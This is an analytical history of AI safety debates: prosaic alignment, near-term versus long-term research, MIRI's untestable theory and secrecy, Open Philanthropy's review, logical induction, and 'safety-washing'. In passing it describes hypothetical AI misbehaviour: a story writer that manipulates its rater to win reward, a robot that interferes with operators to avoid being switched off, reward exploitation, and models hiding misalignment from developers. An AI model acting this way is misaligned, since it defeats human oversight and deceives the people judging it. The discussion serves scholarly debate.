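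Many researchers thought it was too early to work on alignment because nobody knew what advanced AI would look like. Christiano replied that if AGI turns out to be prosaic, researchers may already know enough to start. He also argued that not knowing the design reduces the value of the work only by a limited amount. Suppose each possible design needs a completely different approach to alignment, and the most likely design has probability $p$. A researcher who bets on that design has a chance $p$ of doing useful work. Knowing the right design in advance would raise that chance to 1, making the work at most $1/p$ times as valuable. If $p$ is 25%, work done without that knowledge is at least a quarter as productive, so not knowing the design is a poor reason for not working at all. Christiano added that an hour of alignment work might be worth ten times more if AI arrived within 15 years than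 if it came later, and that AI was more likely to arrive that soon if AGI was prosaic.

Christiano's argument is a weaker defence of near-term safety research than it may seem. He was recommending work on how to align a very powerful system made with present methods, which is different from making today's image classifiers more reliable. He also put less weight than Amodei on feedback. Building prosaic AGI would produce some experimental data, he wrote, but a lack of such data was not what held back the existing approaches to alignment. They were so undeveloped that researchers would need some good ideas before they knew which experiments to run.

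MIRI itself had a group that worked on the same assumption. Its leader, Jessica Taylor, explained the approach in a 2016 conference talk that became MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. Taylor assumed that future AI would in many ways resemble a more powerful version of present machine learning, that AGI would probably arrive within a couple of decades, and that it was a good idea to build systems that carry out a particular large task, such as curing cancer. Taylor was not confident that all three assumptions were true, but thought them plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives.

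Taylor's method was to take a present system, suppose that its scores keep rising, and ask what would go wrong. One example is a program that writes stories and is rewarded according to how good a person thinks they are. If it is less intelligent than its reader, it may already do best by plagiarising, provided the reader does not recognise the copy. If it is much more intelligent, it may do best by manipulating the reader into giving a bad story a high mark. Another example is a robot whose goal is for there to be a sandwich in the room. Like the paperclip machine, it has a reason to keep making success more certain. Making a sandwich has a 99.9% chance of success, and most of the remaining risk is that somebody switches the robot off. Preventing that may raise the chance to 99.9999%, which gives the robot a reason to interfere with its operators.

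Adversarial examples already showed some of these failures. In one, by Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues, a tiny change to a photograph switched a classifier's answer from panda, with 57% confidence, to gibbon, with 99%. Taylor expected such errors to become more common and more dangerous as systems searched a wider range of solutions than people would think of.

These examples make it plausible that failures will carry over from present systems to future ones, but they are much weaker evidence that remedies will carry over too. For example, plagiarism and manipulation have the same cause, but software that detects copied text would do nothing about a manipulative author.

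Others at MIRI doubted that anybody could align prosaic AGI at all, and expected that people would first need to understand intelligence much more deeply. Christiano answered that showing a problem has no solution is very hard, because it means ruling out every possible approach. He added that if they were right, the world needed to know early, since its only protection would then be an agreement not to build such systems. Work on the problem would therefore be useful even if it failed.

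Yudkowsky criticized Christiano's solution in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). The proposal was roughly to have many copies of a weak but trustworthy system work together, train a stronger system to imitate the group, and repeat. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's answer to each difficulty seemed to make another one worse, and that he could not see any version of the scheme in which everything worked at once. He was objecting to one remedy, which leaves open whether AGI will be prosaic. The anonymous donor went further and thought MIRI's turn towards machine learning was a mistake. The rise of large language models has since made the first of Taylor's assumptions look much more plausible. Häggström notes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that these models have also made the overlap between present and future concerns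 especially obvious.

### Credibility with machine learning researchers

In 2016 most machine learning researchers did not want to discuss superintelligence. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ariel Conn, who watched all four of that summer's White House symposia on AI, noticed that speakers insisted on discussing only short-term issues and then described research on control, transparency and bias. Conn thought these topics mattered for advanced AI too, so the speakers were already working on part of the long-term problem.

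The credibility argument is that machine learning researchers will listen to other researchers. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers*, a blog post from June 2018, describes a gap between philosophers who reason about extinction and scientists who test programs on data. The scientists were likely to scoff at a philosopher who called their work dangerous, so the post recommends people who can show them problems in systems they already use. The scientists can recognize these problems without first agreeing that superintelligence is possible.

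Sceptics had thought that people worried about long-term risks were vague, but the paper stated problems in a form where "you can actually sit down and write a paper on it". Amodei saw some signs that this worked. After he moved to OpenAI, several newcomers and established researchers said they wanted to work on these topics. He thought too few people had been doing so a year earlier, but that the number was becoming healthier.

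The best-known convert was Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI and a prominent critic of long-term worries, who said of *Concrete Problems*, "These are the right people asking the right questions." The paper won his approval for safety research but did not change his mind about the long-term problem. Three months after it came out, he published an article headed "No, the experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity", to which Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote a reply. In 2018 the *New York Times* quoted Etzioni as saying that, among AI scientists, worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument". An outspoken sceptic is harder to persuade than most people, and the argument has more to do with students who had not yet taken sides. But if they reacted as Etzioni did, the field would have gained many people working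 under the name "AI safety" and few working on what MIRI meant by it.

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2018) explains how concern about present systems might lead to concern about future ones. Researchers who start to care about the social effects of their work are likely to think about ethics, and some will come to care about future generations, as many people worried about long-term AI did. Baum also argues that norms last, so researchers who get used to asking whom their systems might harm will still ask when the systems are far more powerful. He compares this with the durability of norms against slavery and racism, which is encouraging but shows only that some norms last.

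The Future of Life Institute (2018) argued that current and long-term work barely competed for talent, because they attract different kinds of people. Somebody who cares mainly about social justice is more likely to study biased algorithms, and somebody who cares mainly about the distant future is more likely to study superintelligence. This answers the complaint that near-term work takes researchers away from long-term problems, but it also suggests that few near-term researchers will later take up those problems.

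Some also hoped that becoming experts on present problems would give people a say in later decisions about advanced AI. The anonymous donor doubted that expertise on narrow topics would lead to influence later. The doubt seems reasonable, since a government that trusts someone on car makers' liability has no particular reason to consult the same person about a system that could escape human control. The doubt is weaker for technical experts at companies that go on to build advanced systems, because they will already be there when decisions are made. Critch's warning about jobs in capabilities research still applies to them.

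### The same habits and institutions

In a column for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) traced harm from AI to a field that builds the technology for its own sake. In this account, a researcher who wants only to build a better image recogniser and one who wants only to build a superintelligence both concentrate on the task and ignore the consequences. That neglect is an obstacle for everyone who worries about the consequences, whether soon or far off. Baum therefore proposed replacing the dispute between people worried about near-term AI and people worried about long-term AI with a division between those who develop AI for its intellectual interest and those who develop it to benefit society.

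The harms can also share a technical cause. Baum imagined a military drone that kills civilians along with its targets, and a share-trading superintelligence that physically attacks people. In both cases the harm is a side effect of a machine pursuing some other goal. Governments are badly prepared for both, because computer scientists have little tradition of advising them and companies pay AI experts far more than governments do. Baum expected work on near-term policy to help, because lawyers who study self-driving cars learn how AI works, and agencies that regulate present systems have to hire people who understand them.

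Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who both worked at Cambridge, made a similar case in a short 2019 article, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. They called the division between the two camps a mistake. They argued that people worried about the long term should pay attention to current issues because the policies, research directions and collaborations chosen now could significantly affect what happens later. People worried about current issues, they added, could learn from the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning.

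The weakness of this argument is that people who agree that AI should benefit society can still disagree about how to divide a budget. Baum explains why the long-term camp sets aside even serious present injustices. If every life counts equally, and far more people may live in the future than are alive now, then an issue matters mostly through its effect on the distant future. Racial bias in American sentencing may have little such effect. Baum notes the irony that opposition to racism rests on the same principle of equality. From the other camp, Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2016 that the fear of superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems" of discrimination and inequality.

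Baum's practical advice also comes close to what the critics feared. Baum says it will often be worthwhile to emphasise near-term issues, since researchers and politicians care more about them. A movement that follows this advice could spend all its effort on the easy issues and keep promising to reach the hard one. The outcome depends on whether people switch when the time comes, and Baum expects them to because of the argument from durable norms.

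Two later works suggest that the reconciliation was slow. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas took up the call to connect the camps and proposed a more modest form of cooperation, in which people support the same policy for different reasons without first settling their differences. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) still found the two research communities working separately, although some of their technical work overlapped. For example, ethics researchers who study transparency and safety researchers who study interpretability both want to know how opaque systems work internally.

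The camps would have a reason to keep apart if attention to one took attention from the other. The Future of Life Institute suggested that the media could, in theory, avoid this trade-off by giving nearly all their airtime to current concerns. People worried about dilution would hardly welcome that, because the public would hear almost nothing about the hard problem. Häggström describes two studies from 2023, when warnings about extinction were suddenly all over the news. One found that the attention and resources going to AI ethics rose substantially during the rest of the year, though other causes may explain the rise. The other, an experiment, found that people who had first read about AI safety concerns became more willing to support action on ethical problems. So attention to one set of problems need not come at the expense of the other. But neither study tested the charge of dilution,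 which is that work on present harms hurts efforts to prevent a catastrophe.

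## The counter-charge that theoretical alignment work could not be tested

People who preferred experiments had their own complaint about the theorists. In 2016 Olah put it mildly, writing that most earlier discussion of AI risk was hypothetical. Others called the theorists' work "unfalsifiable", which strictly means that no possible observation would count against it. In practice critics used the word for three different complaints: that nobody could check a prediction of catastrophe until the catastrophe happened, that outsiders could not tell whether MIRI's mathematics was good or useful, and that outsiders could not even read most of MIRI's new research, which it kept private from late 2018.

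Answering one of these complaints may not answer the others. For example, anyone can check a published proof, but the proof may be irrelevant to the machines people end up building.

### "String theory for computer programmers"

In October 2016 Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave a conference talk in Zagreb against the argument of Bostrom's book. In the text of the talk, *Superintelligence* (2016), published on his website Idle Words, he called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers". He said it was fun to think about but "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". The website Boing Boing repeated the line as late as June 2026, in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026).

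Cegłowski described two ways to judge a strange claim. You can examine the arguments, which is the inside view, or look at who is making them, which is the outside view. If people in robes come to your door with an irrefutable case that a UFO is coming in two years, you would prepare for the UFO on the inside view and conclude that you are talking to a cult on the outside view. Cegłowski thought the arguments about superintelligence were weak, but he did not trust even a good argument by itself because he knew he was easy to persuade.

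His talk opens with an example that sits awkwardly with the remark about string theory. In 1945 the physicists at Los Alamos wondered whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy:

$$^{14}\mathrm{N} + {}^{14}\mathrm{N} \rightarrow {}^{24}\mathrm{Mg} + \alpha + 17.7\ \mathrm{MeV}$$

If the heat from each reaction had set off enough others, the fire would have spread. The physicists could not test this safely, so they calculated the risk, decided that the margin of safety was satisfactory, and went ahead. Cegłowski thinks their confidence was justified because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. So he accepts that people may act on a prediction they cannot test in advance, as long as it follows from a theory they have tested in other cases.

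That is a better objection to Bostrom than the one about string theory, because nobody has a theory of intelligence comparable to nuclear physics. Cegłowski makes this objection too, comparing our understanding of the mind to alchemy in the seventeenth century. The alchemists experimented diligently, kept notebooks and asked good questions, but their instruments were too crude to weigh gases. They could not discover that the products of a reaction weigh as much as the starting materials, and without that discovery they could not develop chemistry.

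Matthew Gray conceded in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI is "a huge problem". He argued that how far people can rely on experiment depends on how much harm a failed experiment would do. Anyone can test an idea about sandcastles, but a full test of a new aeroplane may kill the pilot, so engineers do more of the work on paper first. Existential risks are at the far end of this scale, so people have to rely heavily on argument, though they should still test whatever they can. Gray also distrusted the outside view, which judges a claim by how similar claims have turned out, because it would also lead people to reject unusual claims that are true. For example, it would have led people to bet against the Wright brothers because so many earlier people had wrongly believed they could fly.

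Gray quoted Yudkowsky's method for checking ideas without experiments, which is to ask how you would solve the problem with unlimited computing power. Nobody can disprove the suggestion that some mixture of learning algorithms might do the job. If you ignore the limits on computing power, however, you can make an idea simple enough to write on a whiteboard, and then other people can point at it and say "Wrong". This will catch a bad solution, but it won't show whether the problem on the whiteboard is one that real machines will have.

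Gray did name some beliefs that could change. If any of the following turned out to be false, Gray would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski:

- A machine can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent.
- Other things being equal, more computational ability brings more power.
- Machines can use that ability to improve themselves, in a feedback loop whose doubling time is closer to weeks than to years.
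- Companies have strong economic reasons to build autonomous agents that roughly maximise whatever objective they are given.
- Human empathy and restraint depend partly on special features of the brain, so it is easier to build a general problem solver without them.

People can gather evidence on at least the last three without waiting for a disaster, by watching what companies build, measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, and checking whether systems that learn from human writing pick up any human restraint. For instance, years of gradual improvement would count against the doubling time of weeks. So Gray's case for worrying is partly falsifiable, although its conclusion is not.

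### How Open Philanthropy tried to judge MIRI's research

The quality of MIRI's mathematics is a separate question, and in 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy made a serious attempt to assess it. MIRI sent it five papers and results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. All five belonged to what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", the central part of agent foundations. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes this as working out how to design agents that reason well and behave as intended "even in situations never envisioned by the programmers". Four of the five dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove. The fifth dealt with how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself.

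Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them reviewed each of four papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, reviewed the remaining result, which was unpublished, after an in-person presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it was supposed to make advanced AI safer. Then the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

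Most of the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on theorem-proving software, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. The advisers thought the output as a whole was about what an intelligent unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They generally did not believe that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing the risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Ten years later, that scenario looks much more likely. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

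Several facts weaken the verdict a little. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured MIRI's newer staff, so the five results were not simply MIRI's best work. All four advisers had also just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the main statement of the rival approach. Christiano, though, had thought about these questions longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy thought his optimism might come from a deeper understanding of the problem.

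MIRI had also predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time to discuss the work. If that was right, the lukewarm reviews were very weak evidence. But it also supports the critics' charge, because if only long conversations can reveal the value of some research, most donors and scientists cannot distinguish it from research that has no value. Open Philanthropy's staff saw no compelling alternative to the methods they were already using.

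The anonymous donor who reviewed AI safety organisations every December admired MIRI but also found the quality of its work hard to judge independently. In 2017 the donor wrote that this was because the work was abstract, required considerable belief in MIRI's long-term vision and rarely had nearer-term uses. The donor said that a paper on logical uncertainty by Vadim Kosoy seemed impressive but "I didn't really understand it".

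### Logical induction: what a proof settles

The unpublished result was logical induction, which MIRI released in September 2016. MIRI described it as a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to conjectures in a way that "outpaces deduction". It is an unusually clear example of which parts of theoretical work people can check.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for doubt about mathematics. Mathematics already determines whether the trillion-trillion-trillionth digit of π is a 7, so an ideal reasoner should give that claim a probability of 0 or 1. But a reasonable person who has not computed the digit would say about one in ten. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI wanted a general rule for what to believe before the answer has been computed.

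"Logical Induction" models a reasoner as a market. For each mathematical statement $\varphi$ there is a share that pays one dollar if $\varphi$ is true, and the share's price on day $n$, written $P_n(\varphi)$, is the reasoner's probability for $\varphi$ on that day. A slow, reliable process keeps adding to a list of proven statements. The traders are computer programs that look at the prices each day and decide fairly quickly what to buy and sell. A trader exploits the market if, across all outcomes that the proofs so far have not ruled out, its possible losses stay within some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The prices must be set so that no such trader can exploit the market.

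Suppose that $\varphi$ is a theorem that nobody has proved yet, and that its price stays at 90 cents forever. One trader buys a share every day. If the proof appears on day 50, the trader has spent $45, which is the most it could have lost. Every share is then certain to be worth a dollar, so each purchase earns 10 cents. By day 10,000 the trader has made $1,000, and its profit grows without limit as it keeps buying. It has exploited the market, so a market that obeys the rule cannot leave the price at 90 cents. The same argument works for any fixed price below a dollar, so the price of a theorem must approach $1.

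More surprisingly, a market that obeys the rule can price some theorems accurately before the list of proofs reaches them. If a program can easily write out an endless series of theorems, the market eventually prices each one close to $1 as it appears, even if its proof would take vastly longer to find. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a market exists and gave an algorithm for running one. Roughly, the algorithm combines all possible traders into one large firm, then sets each day's prices so that the firm's trades earn next to nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true.

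Any competent mathematician can check the proof, whatever their views on superintelligence. In that respect the theorem is easier to test than most claims about machine learning. But the proof does not show whether an advanced AI will reason like this market, or whether understanding the market would help anyone to align it. Nor can people run the algorithm on a real problem to see whether it helps, because it is far too slow. The main guarantees describe what happens eventually, and give no useful figure for how long the prices take to become sensible.

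The result helped MIRI win much more money. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years, meant to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget. The main new evidence was one very positive review of logical induction, written by a researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom people in machine learning generally regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. By then it had also made more grants in the area, and it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

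On balance, its advisers' opinions still left the staff sceptical about the value of MIRI's research. But they wrote that there was now a "much more robust" case that the research had a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable. This is a reasonable basis for a grant, but it rests heavily on the opinion of one person, who was better placed to judge the mathematics than its use to a future engineer.

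Dewey published a personal, provisional assessment in the same year that focused on relevance. Dewey thought it fairly unlikely that highly reliable agent design would apply to the systems people eventually built, noted that few AI researchers supported it, and found research on machines that learn to reason from people more promising. Five years later, Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, still called the approach one of the most controversial, and its supporters made different claims for it. Some hoped to build an agent directly from a finished theory, and they will have failed if people build advanced AI by other means. Others only hoped to become less confused about reasoning so that they could help other people foresee and fix problems, and it is much harder to say what would count as failure for that aim.

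### Research that stayed private

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. It worried that some results might help others build dangerous systems sooner, a fear Soares later expressed about alignment research in general. MIRI published essentially nothing in 2018. The donor already knew of one result, from about 2010, that MIRI had held back for similar reasons and never released. But the donor had understood that any secret research would run alongside the public programmes, and had not expected nearly everything to become secret.

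The donor found this "very awkward to deal with". Insisting on seeing results pushes researchers to release things that may be dangerous, but accepting secrecy leaves donors with no protection against abuse. An organisation might stay quiet because it had found nothing worth publishing, because its staff enjoyed thinking they had exciting secrets, or because it was doing something bad. The donor considered having a few large funders read the private work and vouch for it, but MIRI had not told the donor of any such arrangement. Secrecy also harmed the rest of the field, because hiding the best work makes a subject look unproductive to people who might have joined it.

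Secrecy would make a company's experiments just as hard to assess as MIRI's theory. But for MIRI, the secrecy policy removed the one check that had worked in its favour. An outstanding machine learning researcher had read its work on logical induction and said it was good. If MIRI had found the result two years later, that researcher might never have seen it. Because almost nobody could see what MIRI was doing, it was also harder for its supporters to argue that its research was getting closer to solving the alignment problem while research on present systems was not.

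### Cannonballs before rockets

Yudkowsky answered the complaint about relevance with *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue set in a world that has aircraft and wants to send a rocket to the Moon, but has never developed the mathematics of orbits. Beth works at an institute that everyone finds eccentric because it studies how to fire an imaginary cannonball so fast that it circles the Earth for ever. Her questioner, Alfonso, can't see how this relates to real rockets. Beth replies that nobody yet knows where to point a rocket to reach the Moon, even on idealised assumptions, and that pointing it at the Moon's current position would not work. She wants to become less confused so that people can one day ask the right questions about real rockets, though she does not expect the final rocket to look like a cannonball.

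The donor enjoyed the dialogue but was not sure it would convince outsiders. At most, it might show someone who thought deep understanding was never necessary that it sometimes is. That seems about right, because the reader already knows that orbital mechanics was the correct theory for reaching the Moon. It is still an open question whether agent foundations is like orbital mechanics or like the many elegant theories that turned out to be useless.

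Newton could also check his theory long before anyone built a rocket. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as we are. If gravity weakens with the square of distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at 1/3,600 the rate of a falling apple, or about 0.0027 metres per second per second. The size and period of its orbit give the same figure. Agent foundations has had no comparable result, in which its theory predicted a fact about existing minds or machines to two digits and other theories did not.

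Yudkowsky also asked the sceptics for predictions in return. In an October 2017 essay, he argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for AGI, no event after which everyone would agree it was time to worry. So he asked people who thought it was too early what they expected to see, before the world ended, that would change their minds. He had once asked a panel of prominent AI people to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered an answer. The challenge was fair, since a sceptic who would accept no evidence short of a disaster also holds an unfalsifiable view, but it is equally fair to ask Yudkowsky what would reassure him.

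### The charge returns in 2025

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods will kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, answered that the book's method was closer to theology than to science. The three have a stake in the dispute, since they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and their essay begins by noting that their critics think this will destroy the world. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they ask for a theory that also makes testable predictions about weaker systems. They note that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training, and that the systems are rarely if ever caught plotting to kill everyone.

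Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues replied that you could dismiss any good behaviour in this way. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. The comparison is only partly fair. We trust the colleague because we know a great deal about colleagues, but nobody has any experience of machines that are much more capable than people. And if the office sacked anyone who did not bring cookies, bringing them would be weak evidence of generosity, though still slight evidence against poison.

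In *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, an online commentator who signs as S.K. went through the essay line by line. S.K. pointed out that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model with bad goals would gain nothing by trying. If so, both sides should expect no takeover attempts yet, and the lack of them favours neither side.

Barnett and colleagues have a better argument against the claim that humanity gets only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a line between the time before an AI can kill everyone, when engineers can correct their mistakes, and the time after, when they can't. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between, when AI systems will resemble Microsoft, which they say would be hard to shut down but could not conquer the world. During that period, people could still see problems and fix them. They cite language models,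 which became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as OpenAI released them, found faults and patched them. S.K. answered with *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, in which developers miss the signs of misalignment in one model and discover the problem only through its successor. A story can show that this might happen, but not how likely it is. Evidence could at least help settle this part of the dispute. If increasingly powerful systems fail for years in visible ways that people can repair, the idea of a sharp line will look worse.

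When *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* reappeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, one commenter objected that many arguments about AI risk are necessarily logical, not empirical. The commenter argued that if a person can think of a way for a system to deceive its trainers, that is reason enough to worry that a system more capable than people will do the same. A critic of Yudkowsky on the forum questioned whether MIRI deserved credit, as some people claimed, for predicting the ways in which modern systems misbehave. Researchers had seen a learning program exploit its reward as early as 1998, when a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for driving towards a goal but not penalised for driving away rode in circles. The critic argued that an observation everyone in a field already expected does little to support any one theory.

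The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo rejected the charge against Bostrom's book in a discussion under *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, but agreed that the book would have been more impressive if it had made bold near-term predictions that then came true.

### Acting on a claim that nobody can test yet

Suppose that one theory, $H_1$, says that AI will grow steadily more capable and then kill everyone, and another, $H_2$, says that it will grow just as capable and do no such thing. Bayes' rule gives the effect of any observation $E$ on the odds between them:

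$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

If both theories make the same predictions until the last day, the first fraction on the right is 1 for all evidence before then, and the odds do not change. Unfalsifiability in this sense is therefore no reason to lower the probability of $H_1$, but people who believe $H_1$ also cannot claim that events have been confirming it.

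Some of them do seem to have become more confident as AI has improved, but they may not realise this implies that other results should have made them less confident. If you give a theory a probability of 50%, and a result that you think is as likely as not would raise this to 60%, then the absence of that result must lower it to 40%, because the two must average 50%. So it is fair to ask anyone who says the last ten years have strengthened the case for doom what would have weakened it.

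There may be no quick way to make theoretical alignment work easier to test. In *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson asked what a formal model would need to contain to be informative about the arguments that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme, will result in the extinction of humanity". Each condition they found made the model considerably more complicated, so they raised the possibility that the danger could be real but undetectable by current scientific methods.

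The economist Tyler Cowen drew a reassuring conclusion from ignorance like this. He argued that nobody can foresee such futures, and that people who keep trying grow too pessimistic because it is easier to describe how everything is destroyed than how it all holds together. The last point is a good reason to distrust vivid scenarios. But Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that "it will be fine" does not follow from "nobody knows what will happen".

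How much to do about an untestable danger depends on how likely it is and how much the precaution requires. The Los Alamos calculation took a few physicists some of their time, so it was worth doing even if the fear was far-fetched. MIRI's whole budget in 2016 was about $2 million a year, and a modest chance that its research mattered could justify that. Stopping everyone in the world from building superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, would require far more, so it needs a firmer estimate of the danger, though not near certainty. S.K. remarks that if superintelligence had an 80% chance of bringing utopia and a 20% chance of genocide, building it would still be a bad idea. Few people would disagree, but neither the theorists nor their critics can show that the chance of genocide is 20% and not 2%.

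## Where the word "safety-washing" came from and what it accuses people of

Safety-washing means presenting work or an organisation as contributing more to safety than it does. As long as nobody can test whether a piece of research makes a catastrophe less likely, a company can call its product safe, or a researcher can call an ordinary paper "safety research", with little risk of being proved wrong. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", which the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined in 1986 after noticing hotel cards that asked guests to help the environment by reusing their towels. The hotels saved money on laundry, and Westerveld suspected that this was their real purpose.

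### Ethics washing, 2018–2019

Critics of technology companies first adapted the word to AI as "ethics washing". *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) credits the term to the law scholar Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. Wagner complained that companies and governments were offering ethics as an easy substitute for law. On one conference panel, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved, but blamed the British government for the transfer of 1.6 million people's health data to DeepMind without a legal basis.

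The European Commission had promised ethics guidelines for AI based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and Wagner asked why it did not simply apply the Charter. Nobody can go to court to enforce a right that exists only in voluntary guidelines. The Commission hinted at stricter rules but did not say what would trigger them, so Wagner expected that companies would have to break the guidelines often and publicly before the Commission acted.

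Wagner also listed minimum conditions for taking an ethics programme seriously. Among other things, an organisation should accept independent outside oversight, give reasons for choosing some values over others, and state what happens when its promises conflict with the law. An outsider can check most of these without settling any question in moral philosophy.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the 52 experts who had spent nine months on the Commission's guidelines, made the charge again when they came out in April 2019. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints parts of his op-ed, which called the result a compromise he was not proud of but still the best document in the world on the subject. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* reconstructs the drafting from interviews with Metzinger and other members. The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, an algorithm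 developer for the retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included research on autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. Industry representatives, who held half the seats counting their lobbying associations, pushed to delete the term, and it does not appear in the final text. Metzinger used "ethics washing" to mean that companies keep an ethical debate going to delay or prevent laws. He added in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) that they funded academic research for the same reason.

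The group also deleted a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems intelligent enough to become independent of people. Metzinger thought these scenarios very unlikely but did not want to ignore them. Häggström, who had worked with him on some text that the group did not use, shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). Some of the resistance came from outside industry. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the section stayed. A footnote survived, in which some members mention superintelligence as a possible risk and many others call it unrealistic. For people worried about extinction, this was a plain case of a broad document on AI leaving out their problem. But it is a poor example of washing, because Dignum and Floridi objected to the section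 openly and the footnote records the disagreement.

Similar words soon appeared. MIT Media Lab's *Beware corporate machinewashing of AI* proposed "machinewashing" for publicity that gives an unverifiable impression of change. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, observed that people in technology policy increasingly identified the word "ethics" itself with companies' shallow displays of good behaviour, so criticism of the displays was turning into contempt for ethics.

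### Who used "safety-washing" first

Scholl (2022) proposed the word in *Safetywashing*, posted on 1 July 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk. It caught on quickly. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, later said he had used it at least once every week or two over the previous year.

Jacques Thibodeau, who had worked in AI ethics in 2018, then commented that the word was older. Thibodeau recalled hearing it a lot at the time and thought it was well known in the AI ethics community. Scholl replied that searching Google and LessWrong before writing the post had turned up little, but that the word was a natural enough variation on "greenwashing". Thibodeau thought most of the conversations had been on Twitter and maybe Slack.

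Brief searches of the web and research papers turn up no dated written use from before 2020. This is weak evidence against Thibodeau's recollection, because search engines don't index Slack messages and miss many old tweets. But the recollection is weak evidence too. Scholl's reply mentions a post from January 2023, so Thibodeau was remembering conversations from about five years earlier. By then "safetywashing" was common on LessWrong, and he could easily have confused it with "ethics washing", which people in AI ethics demonstrably used in 2018.

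Even if the memory is exact, Thibodeau did not say what people meant by the word. They could have been complaining about self-driving cars, for example. No record shows anyone using it between 2016 and 2019 to accuse near-term research of diluting the alignment problem, although Critch's 2018 email described much the same pattern without naming it.

### Three accusations under one name

Scholl's main example of greenwashing is a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron. Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl took this from a book plainly hostile to Chevron and warned that it might be misleading. Greenwashing can still do some good, and Scholl guessed the towel cards were mildly good for the environment. The problem is that the company's concern depends on what it gains from looking concerned.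 Scholl expected the same in AI alignment, because the field was attracting more money and attention every year.

The AI example was a new company that wanted to train a model to use every piece of software that other programs can control. The company called this the safest path to general intelligence. As Scholl understood the argument, the training would collect feedback about what people want, and people often want AI systems to act for them. Scholl had read only the company's website but guessed that the project would make it harder to keep advanced AI safe. One commenter could not imagine a smart person believing such a claim, but thought it might placate politicians and ease the consciences of people building the technology.

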